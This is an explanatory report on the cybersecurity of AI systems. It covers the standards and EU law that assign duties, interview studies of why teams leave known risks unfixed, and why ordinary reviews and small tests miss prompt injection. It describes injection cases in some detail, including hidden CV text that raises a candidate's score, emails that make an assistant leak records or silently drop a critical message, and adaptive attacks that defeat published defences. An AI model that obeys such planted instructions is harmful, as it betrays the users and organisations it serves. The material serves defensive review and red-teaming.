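The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a version as TS 104 223 in April 2025. TS 104 223's successor, EN 304 223, has nearly the same content and became a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies still don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

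Both documents assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their infrastructure, and data custodians control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The insurer would hold all three, because it built a system around the model, runs it and controls the customer records. The supplier is also a developer, so the two companies have to agree which of them carries out each developer duty. The UK code probably doesn't cover firms that sell models without developing or deploying them.

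ETSI distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). For a supplier in the developer role, the difference determines what its customers can expect to learn.

| Subject | Requirement for the developer | Recommendation for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Tell the system operator | Describe the possible impact and what to do about it |
| Public training data | Record where it came from and how the model uses it | Make the documentation available to operators |
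| Testing | Test models and systems before release | Share the findings with operators |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible and notify operators | Test a major update like a new model, and offer previews and fixed versions |

The standard sets stricter requirements for operators than for suppliers. Operators must assess the risk of any external component, investigate external providers and test the system before deploying it. They must also repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented one. Suppliers are only advised to share much of the information that would help with these checks.

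The EU AI Act, which is binding law, distinguishes three parties: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer that uses the system. Buyers can easily misread "provider". According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a company that develops a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider for the Act's transparency rules, so an insurer that does this could be a provider even though another company trained the model.

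The Act's main cybersecurity duties concern high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail, and the provider must ensure that they do. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. Separately, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models against attack.

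The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates.

| Duties | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
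| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of AI systems | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit decisions | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so a recruitment assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a CV would raise a legal issue under the Act from December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. It is not obvious whether a supplier's new model version would count as such a change.

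The insurer's assistant would probably not be high-risk, because it answers routine questions. Data protection law would still cover the customer records, but the Act would not require the insurer to defend the assistant against prompt injection.

A buyer can also take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If the insurer bought a general-purpose assistant and used it to assess life insurance applicants, a high-risk use, it would become the system's provider under the amended Article 25, and the original provider would have to help it comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the original provider escapes that duty if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk uses, so one sentence in the supplier's terms could leave the insurer solely responsible for the system.

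## Why do development teams leave known AI risks unaddressed?

After an organisation decides who is responsible for a risk, someone on the development team still has to find time to build a safeguard, change the product and accept that it may work less well. Developers put this off even for risks they can describe in detail.

The fullest evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams who were building agents for people to use directly. Customer support and IT were the most common settings, with seven developers each. All 35 had already worked on the risks of their agents, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers.

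### The questionnaire, the ranking and the bow-tie

Each developer first completed a questionnaire, describing their agent and choosing the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, which included fairness, reliability and safety, and privacy protection and security. For each principle they chose, they rated how relevant several risks were to their product. The researchers took these risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that covers attacks on an agent's tools, leaks of confidential data, biased decisions and job losses.

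Each interview lasted about an hour. The developer first recalled the last time their team had discussed a risk related to each of their three principles. They then ranked five risks by importance on an online whiteboard and explained why they had put one first and another last. The researchers had picked these five at random from the risks the developer had rated as relevant.

The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, named after the shape of its diagram. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and put it in the middle. They added its causes and the safeguards against them on the left, and its consequences and the safeguards that would limit the damage on the right. For the insurer's email assistant, the leak of a policyholder's record would go in the middle. A hidden instruction in an email would be a cause, with an identity check as the safeguard. Further leaks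 before anybody noticed would be a consequence, and an alert for unusual replies might limit them.

In the ranking exercise, developers ranked only risks that fell under the principles they had chosen, and two who chose transparency, performance and accountability had no attacks among their five risks. The bow-tie exercise covered only a risk that the team had tried to reduce. Most of the interview evidence about neglected risks therefore comes from the conversation around the exercises.

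### Which risks got attention

The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's success. In explaining their rankings, 14 considered whether the agent would do its task well, 13 whether people would use it, and 12 how bad a failure would be after launch. Eleven considered legal compliance, and nine clients' concerns or current business goals.

A technical specialist working on a sales agent thought of risks as "the pieces that would inhibit function". This person ranked redundant actions first, because an agent that repeats steps frustrates its users, and ranked attacks on the agent's external resources and unauthorised use fourth and fifth. Others took attacks more seriously. An AI engineer working on an agent for corporate services ranked the same two risks first and second.

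Client demand could raise a risk's priority. One developer prioritised the risk of personal data reaching outside tools because clients always worried about it. By contrast, a research scientist on an IT agent ranked a risk called "exploit trust mismatch" last and described it as "much longer along the road map, not right now". Lee and colleagues describe this as the risk of exploiting users' trust in the agent, but in their list of risks the phrase refers to attackers using injection to get past a trust boundary. The team seems to have postponed something very close to prompt injection, although the scientist may have misread the label.

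Teams that rank risks by their effect on the product probably underrate security risks. An insurer's AI assistant, for example, would answer routine questions equally well whether or not an attacker could trick it into revealing other customers' records, so nothing would look wrong until somebody tried. A team that thinks mainly about performance and adoption will give such a weakness low priority unless a client or regulator asks about it.

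Developers did not always work on the risks they ranked highly. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them, but said the team was short of engineers and had "prioritized other functionalities first".

### What stopped the work

The developers described the following obstacles to recognising risks and building safeguards.

| Obstacle | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
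|---|---|
| Engineering cost of building and maintaining safeguards | 22 |
| Safeguards that behave inconsistently | 17 |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Lack of mature safeguards | 13 |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| No good way to measure the risk | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Agents too new for established guidance | 9 |
| Cost of extra computation | 6 |
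| Other teams with different priorities | 6 |

Each number is how many developers brought up that point in conversation. Nobody asked all 35 a yes-or-no question about time pressure, so more than nine may have felt it. A difference of two or three between rows means little.

Engineering cost is by far the main reason teams leave known AI risks unaddressed, and it continues after release. A team that adds safeguards to an agent has to maintain rules for which tools the agent can use, checks on the text it receives, and protections for its memory, and update them as attackers find new forms of prompt injection. These safeguards may prevent an incident, but that benefit is hard to weigh against a feature that customers have asked for.

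The 15 developers who described limited ownership mostly meant components that other teams had built or duties they saw as somebody else's. An engineer on a banking agent said, "I'm the tech guy", and regarded regulatory concerns as the organisation's responsibility. A customer support agent depended on another team's tool, which contained a vulnerability. One of the agent's developers said that fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for workarounds.

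Nine developers said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. One described having "zero resources available" and learning alone. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance software at the time, but at least some developers evidently did not get the help they needed from them. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well the board and software covered agents.

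### Safeguards that make the agent less useful

Many of the developers' safeguards restricted the freedom that makes agents worth building. Fifteen safeguards made agents less adaptable by fixing their actions or responses in advance. Eight limited agents' tools, seven made agents ask a person before acting, and five gave them easier goals.

One developer replaced keyword searches with an agent that could write its own database queries, then found its behaviour hard to reproduce. The team made it more predictable by turning it into a "predefined workflow", but this also made it more like the ordinary software it had replaced. Another developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

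The loss varies between safeguards. One team's agent could read a confidential sales database and also use Google Search, so the team prevented it from ever using the two together. Users probably lost very little. Asking a person to confirm the deletion of a policy also takes little effort if deletions are rare. Confirming every email would take much more, and the insurer's staff in the earlier example had stopped reading the replies they approved.

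Another difficulty is that many safeguards are themselves built on language models. Fourteen developers checked their agents' work, some with a second model. Seventeen worried that these model-based safeguards behaved inconsistently, and one said, "you are introducing another point of failure". Written rules had a similar weakness when the agent received them only as instructions. One developer admitted that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints" because the agent could break them.

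Developers had some good reasons to hesitate, since they could spend several weeks on a safeguard, make the product worse and still not know whether the risk had gone down. But access limits enforced by ordinary code work more consistently, even if they reduce flexibility somewhat. Nine developers controlled what data or tools their agents could reach.

The study is limited as evidence about other companies because all 35 developers worked at IBM. The researchers also relied on the developers' accounts without checking them against the products. Three of the researchers who analysed the transcripts were IBM employees. They discussed their interpretations with colleagues outside the company to guard against bias, but developers may still have been careful about what they told an interviewer linked to their employer. IBM did not allow the researchers to collect participants' age or gender,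 so they could not compare views across those groups.

### When testers find a problem nobody wants

Developers can postpone a safeguard quietly if few people outside the team know about the risk. Red teaming makes this harder, because testers attack the system as an adversary would and report what they find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the group had less than a year's red-teaming experience.

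Much of the testers' work concerned harm to users. They checked whether models would produce pornography, misinformation or banned terms, and the researchers excluded two people whose testing did not involve such harms. The findings are therefore only partly about security. However, anyone with unwelcome news about a product would face the pressures the testers described, and one of the most detailed cases involves a security flaw.

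In one case, testers at an outside firm found a way into the backend of AI weather prediction software and paused the sensors that supplied it. Managers had liked an earlier attack, in which the testers made up weather disasters, and thought it could help promote the product on social media. But as the implications became clear, according to one tester, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. The testers disabled the monitoring features that their attacks required, but the defenders had no way to repair the underlying flaw.

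Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance and link it to late testing. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the system's basic design requires expensive rework and delays the launch. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that letting the defenders win would avoid a lot of trouble later.

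A different problem, which the researchers call organisational inertia, occurs when the setup of the tests discourages people from finding much. Testers who work closely with the developers know how the model was trained, and one interviewee said this made testers less creative and more likely to attack where the developers expected. Another said a manager had told testers to use their imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That assumption is dangerous for prompt injection, which is well documented but unsolved.

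Some companies did only enough to avoid trouble with regulators. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that being the safest would harm the customer experience, so the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant. Testers' position in the organisation also made it easier for development teams to resist them. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

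Each of these stories comes from one person, and the researchers did not interview the managers concerned. Some details also reflect Chinese conditions, such as a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled for testers. The interviews are still useful because they describe what can happen after a risk is known. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that organisations need a process for tracking, ranking and fixing findings and checking the fixes, without which red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

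### What companies knew before the chatbots

Teams were neglecting attacks on AI before language models became common in products. Earlier studies looked at machine learning more broadly, mostly at models that classify or predict, such as those that flag fraud or forecast sales. An attacker could fool such a model with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or copy it by sending it many queries. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

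For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a member of the security staff at each of 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. All 28 agreed that the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it.

Most of the 28 organisations in the sample knew little about attacks on machine learning models, and only five claimed working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28.) One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". Others expected the makers of popular software libraries or cloud services to have dealt with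 the problem already. The sample left out start-ups and consisted mainly of organisations in sensitive fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity, where interest in security was probably above average.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found that most had trouble separating attacks on a model from ordinary security threats. For example, an interviewee might start a sentence about fooling a model and end it talking about cryptographic keys.

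Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked why defences were missing. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website, with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. One participant, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, wrongly believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's own systems to fool the models, and so did not worry about this exposure.

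Several interviewees wanted to learn more once the researchers had explained the attacks, but others considered security a separate field. Participants also described obstacles unrelated to understanding, saying that nobody was responsible for protecting the models, that projects left "no time nor energy" for defences, and that clients would not accept less accurate predictions. One participant who built financial models thought that the security staff should adapt, not the modellers.

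*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners that covered their experience of attacks, the risk they expected and seven possible kinds of safeguard. Practitioners who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. Organisations had more safeguards if someone had already got around their AI systems, if the respondent thought an attack was likely, or if they had been using AI for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. The paper's summary of its tests also links knowledge of these attacks to having more safeguards.

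The survey can't establish whether respondents knew about attacks before their companies began installing safeguards or learned about the attacks as a result. Respondents mostly came from the researchers' contacts and online communities, not from a random sample. Only 17% reported that anyone had got around their AI systems, and five described an incident that was clearly an attack on machine learning or something close to it.

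Many respondents who dismissed an attack gave a reason. For poisoning, the most common reason, given by 14 people, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Others doubted that anyone would bother to attack. Such arguments can be sound for a forecasting model that only staff use, but not for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning showed no significant link with concern, but one of the two results only just missed the usual threshold for significance, and a survey this small can easily fail to detect a real effect.

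Kakkad and colleagues also built two training games, one of which challenged players to corrupt a bakery chatbot's training data. After fifteen students tried the games, more of them than before rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But ten of the students already specialised in information security, and the researchers measured opinions straight after playing. The games may well work as teaching, but nobody has checked whether developers who play them build safer products.

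### Knowledge, incentive or authority?

The studies support three explanations for neglected risks, and each calls for a different remedy. If teams lack knowledge, their employer should train them. If they have no incentive to act, the employer should reserve engineering time for safeguards or refuse to release products without them. If they lack authority, somebody has to give them the power to change or delay the product.

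The insurer's assistant shows why the choice matters. A training course might teach the lead engineer that a customer's email can contain instructions for the model. Training alone could leave the assistant unchanged, because the engineer would have to find time in the sprint for an identity check while the product owner was asking for new features. Extra engineering time would solve that problem, but the records manager could still refuse to restrict the assistant's access to the database.

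Comparing the IBM interviews with the 2023 study seems to suggest that the main obstacle has changed from a lack of knowledge to a lack of incentive, but some of the difference comes from how the researchers recruited participants. Mink and colleagues avoided mentioning security when they recruited, so they met many people who had never thought about it. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had worked on risks, which largely ruled out ignorance as an explanation. Interviews will also always undercount missing knowledge, because people cannot report neglecting an attack they have never heard of.

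The IBM interviews better distinguish a lack of incentive from a lack of authority. The most common obstacle was engineering cost, which teams face even when they control every part of the work. If lack of authority were the main problem, developers would deal with risks in their own components and struggle with everyone else's. The team that built other features first could have built a safeguard without permission, but it needed a reason to put the safeguard ahead of those features.

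Incentives also explain why teams treat some risks differently from others. Clients' worries about personal data and the threat of fines led developers to prioritise some risks, while others stayed on the road map. Grosse and colleagues' finding that past incidents are associated with more safeguards fits this pattern. Similarly, a participant in the 2023 study took security courses because large clients expected certificates.

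However, teams under outside pressure tend to do whatever the client or regulator checks. The e-commerce company that wanted to be second worst was responding rationally to its incentives, and the testers with their lists of sensitive terms were doing what the authorities had asked. A company that required "a completed security review" before every release might get little more than completed forms. A requirement for evidence that the assistant cannot retrieve another customer's record would be harder to meet with paperwork alone.

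Lack of authority best explains why flaws remained when people knew about them and tried to get them fixed. The weather testers had demonstrated the problem, and finding problems was their job. The IBM developer with a vulnerable tool wanted it repaired, but the other team had no reason to help. Training would not have helped the testers or the developer. They needed someone who could force a decision, either a person above both teams or a formal risk owner with a veto.

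Claims about authority need some caution, because "it isn't my responsibility" is also a convenient thing to say. The engineer who identified as "the tech guy" may have had no say over regulatory matters, or may have preferred to leave them alone. It is hard to tell which from an interview. Giving people more authority would help in the first case but change very little in the second.

None of these studies gave training, time and a veto to separate groups of teams and counted the risks each group fixed. The evidence still supports a rough order of measures for teams that already know about a risk. Their employer should first fund the safeguard and make release depend on it, then give somebody the power to settle disputes between teams. More awareness training should come last, since the 35 IBM developers were aware of risks and many still put off safeguards.

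Lack of knowledge remains a serious obstacle, both for developers and for the people who are supposed to catch what they miss. Thirteen IBM developers lacked mature controls and ten lacked good ways to measure the risk, and training cannot fill these gaps until someone works out the methods. A security analyst who assumes a well-known supplier has handled attacks on the model will not ask the development team about them, and a team with a deadline is unlikely to bring them up.

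## Why does an ordinary security review miss attacks on language models?

A reviewer who has never heard of prompt injection will not look for it, but even a careful reviewer who completes every step of an ordinary review can miss it. The review assumes that software can keep the data it processes separate from the instructions it carries out, which is true of databases but not of language models.

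### Data, instructions and the next token

Security staff have dealt with a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can make the database run it as a command, and may be able to copy or change every record.

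Parameterised queries are a complete fix for SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats the text as a value to look up, even if it contains a working command. Reviewers can tell whether the fix is in place by reading the code, because each query either uses parameters or doesn't.

Many security professionals assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, according to David C, who argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence and only predicts the next token, so it has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a SQL query. Developers can mark the outside text as data, train the model to favour their instructions, or run a detector that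 looks for attacks. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They reduce the chance that an attack works, and the best current models resist most attacks. But no reviewer can read the code and confirm that an attack is impossible, so a residual risk remains.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. For example, a printing service might be able to write to any file. A user who isn't allowed to change the accounts file could overwrite it by asking the service to save its output there. Developers fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who made each request and apply that person's rights.

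When the model outputs a request to run a tool, an LLM application can't reliably tell whether the developer's words or a stranger's caused it, because the request depends on every word in the prompt.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protecting them. Safer defaults made the attack rare, but only after a decade of leaks. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if organisations add generative AI to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

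### A CV that passes every check

The invented review below shows how STRIDE might handle David C's CV example, in which a candidate's hidden text tells the model to approve them. In this version, applicants upload CVs to a website, the model scores them one at a time, and recruiters interview the highest-scoring candidates.

| Threat type | What the reviewer confirms | Why the hidden text still works |
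|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Applicants and recruiters log in with a password and a code from their phone | The applicant logs in under their own name |
| Tampering | The connection uses encryption, and nobody can alter a CV after its owner submits it | The CV arrives exactly as the applicant wrote it |
| Repudiation | The log records who uploaded each file, when, and its score | The applicant has nothing to deny, and the log contains a normal upload followed by a high score |
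| Information disclosure | Only the recruiters for a vacancy can open its CVs | The applicant wants an interview, not other people's data |
| Denial of service | The website limits the size and number of uploads | One two-page CV is well within the limits |
| Elevation of privilege | Applicants' accounts cannot open the recruiters' pages or change a score | The applicant's account gains no rights, because the model writes the score |

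The hidden text still determines who gets an interview, even though the reviewer has checked every login, permission and encrypted link and found them all in order.

The data flow diagram wouldn't have helped much. The CV crosses a trust boundary when it arrives at the website, so the reviewer expects the checks there. After that, it looks like internal data. The diagram has one arrow taking the CV to the model and another taking the developer's instructions there, but it doesn't show that text in the CV can override those instructions. Validating the content doesn't work either. A website can reject a date of birth with letters in it, but a CV can contain almost any sentence. Microsoft says more generally that AI systems collapse the trust boundaries that conventional software operates within.

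Some job applicants hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a computer would extract but a person would not see, such as white letters on a white page. They found it in 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. This is a count of attempts, so it doesn't show how many applicants got an interview this way.

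More than 90% of the CVs with hidden text contained no command. The applicants had hidden lists of skills or descriptions of jobs, some as early as 2019, before LLM screening was common. This complicates David C's account, because keeping data and instructions apart would not stop an applicant who hides false data. A better defence is to compare the page a person sees with the text the computer extracts. Zhang and colleagues did this partly with simple rules about font size and colour, then had an LLM judge only the suspicious passages. The method cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV, and they estimated that 86% of the CVs it flagged contained deliberately hidden text.

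Three general-purpose prompt injection detectors did poorly in a test on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden text. Two caught seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87, but only by flagging almost every CV. A reviewer who notes that the team has installed a detector may therefore have learned very little about the risk.

Whether hidden text in a CV changes the candidate's score depends heavily on the model and its settings. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hidden text raised a model's rating of a candidate, using 150 pairs of candidates and jobs. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, raised its rating about 95% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, and between 17% and 26% of the time on the high setting, depending on where in the CV the text was. Adding one line that told the model to reject cheats cut the 95% to about 32%, but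 lines like this also made models reject more honest candidates. These models are now old, but the effect of the settings matters for any review, because the data flow diagram would look the same for both settings.

### Is the checklist at fault?

A defender of STRIDE could reasonably reply that the imaginary reviewer gave up too early. The applicant tampered with the prompt, which contains the employer's instructions, and gained a privilege, because only the employer should be able to approve a candidate. If the model could open other people's CVs, information disclosure would apply as well. The reviewer had the right categories but applied them only to accounts, files and connections, not to the prompt.

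*Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), supports this argument. It uses STRIDE alongside catalogues of known attacks on AI, and this approach readily identifies prompt injection threats. In one example, someone with access to a public healthcare application injects a prompt and receives other patients' data. AWS writes every threat as a sentence with a fixed structure that gives the attacker, what they need, what they do, the result and what is harmed. An entry for the recruitment system might read: "An applicant with permission to upload a CV can hide instructions in it, which leads the model to raise their score, negatively impacting the fairness of selection."

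The AWS examples are good evidence that STRIDE can accommodate prompt injection, but weaker evidence that an ordinary team would find it, because the people who wrote them already knew about it. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, argue that existing threat modelling tools are not adapted to threats specific to language models. They were developing their own tool, so they had some interest in finding the others inadequate. Still, the Microsoft interviews from 2020, in which one security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic", suggest that many reviewers would not have thought to ask about such attacks.

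At this stage of the review, reviewers seem to miss attacks mostly because they don't know what to ask. A reviewer who asks which parts of the prompt come from strangers, and what the model can do after processing them, will probably find the threat with any checklist. The OWASP list of LLM risks and the threat modelling methods made for AI are meant to help reviewers who wouldn't think of these questions themselves.

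Knowing about a threat is enough to put it on the list, but somebody then has to test for it, rate it and decide when the team has dealt with it. In ordinary software, the flaw is usually either present or absent, whereas prompt injection works some of the time.

### What ten failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester sends an insurer's email assistant the same message ten times, with an instruction hidden in it. The assistant ignores the instruction each time, so the report records a pass. The message might still work on a later try, because models usually choose each token with some randomness.

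If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, a tester who makes n tries will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the attack works 1% of the time, a tester who makes ten tries will miss it with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. The tester needs 299 tries to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The same calculation also gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after n failures and no successes. At the 95% level, this is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

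| Tries, all failures | Chance of at least one success if the attack works 1% of the time | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.3% |

The rule of three gives 30% for ten tries, which is a little too high, but it is accurate enough from about 50 tries onwards.

A security test in which every attack fails can still leave a real risk. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers had no successes against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, the rule of three leaves a success rate of up to about 2.3% plausible. At that upper rate, a browsing agent that met 1,000 hostile pages could go wrong about 23 times. The true rate may well be far lower, but 129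 scenarios are too few to establish that.

Small tests also become less informative as models improve. On a different test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts, down from 0.5% for the previous version, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). At 0.2%, a reviewer who makes ten attempts has a 2% chance of finding the weakness, and would need nearly 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. A review with only a few attempts can therefore barely distinguish the safer product from a perfectly secure one.

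Real tries are not independent, which makes the problem worse for testers. Attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and rarely succeed in others, even after many tries. Repeating one attack on one task therefore reveals little about other tasks. The 299 tries in the calculation are enough only for that attack in that situation, and repeating them does not test other attacks.

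Counting attacks can mislead even when the numbers are in the thousands. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then attacked both versions with methods that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other.

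The researchers think that once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording, so a larger collection of attacks can contain more copies without covering more kinds. The test was small, and the researchers deliberately chose 40 tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A supplier that advertises thousands of attempted attacks may have tried only a few kinds.

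### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic treats an attack as a random draw, but a real attacker sees what fails and changes it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, reports that the strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude. After red teamers developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in developing it. The model is long out of date, but newer research has also found a gap between ready-made and tailored attacks.

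In the largest demonstration, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get round a model's safety rules. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The researchers attacked them with an optimisation loop that proposes attacks, scores them and builds on the best, and with a competition of more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One of the defences, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the optimisation loop succeeded more than 95% of the time.

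This should make organisations cautious about promising results for similar defences. *ResumeShield* (2026) tested protections for CV screening on artificial CVs that hid text in nine ways. With filters alone, 16.7% of attacks still worked. Marking where the CV began and ended, and telling the model not to follow any instructions between the markers, stopped every attack in the test. One simulated attacker rephrased commands to get past the filter, but all of them were much weaker than an attacker who searches for text that defeats the markers themselves.

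Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Few job applicants would make that much effort to get an interview, but a criminal who wants an insurer's customer records might.

People without large computing budgets can also attack language models successfully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents running on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical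 deadline as read and left it out of its summary to the user. Employees who check an agent by reading its replies would not notice that kind of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. An outsider would have to find these things out, but could practise on other models first. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. An attacker could therefore refine an email against a strong model on their own account, then send it to a company that uses a weaker one.

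How often attacks succeed now depends heavily on the choice of model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests in which attackers had 15 attempts at each model. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A reviewer whose diagram shows only a box labelled "LLM" would assess both models the same way.

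### Ratings, deadlines and penetration tests

Ordinary assessments rate how likely an attack is, but the likelihood that prompt injection succeeds depends on how many times the attacker tries. Suppose a hidden instruction works on the insurer's assistant 1% of the time. A reviewer using the Government Security Group's scale might call that unlikely and score the likelihood at 1. With an impact of 4, the severity is 4 out of 25. But emails are nearly free, and an attacker who sends 299 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent. The likelihood for the same system is now 5, almost certain, and the severity is 20.

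The success rate also depends on where the organisation uses the model. In VentureBeat's comparison of results for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment produced no successes. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. A team that reused a coding tool's rating for an office assistant would badly underestimate the risk.

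An attack's success rate can also change when the supplier updates the model. In one test by Anthropic, with safeguards switched off and the models reasoning at length, it fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5.

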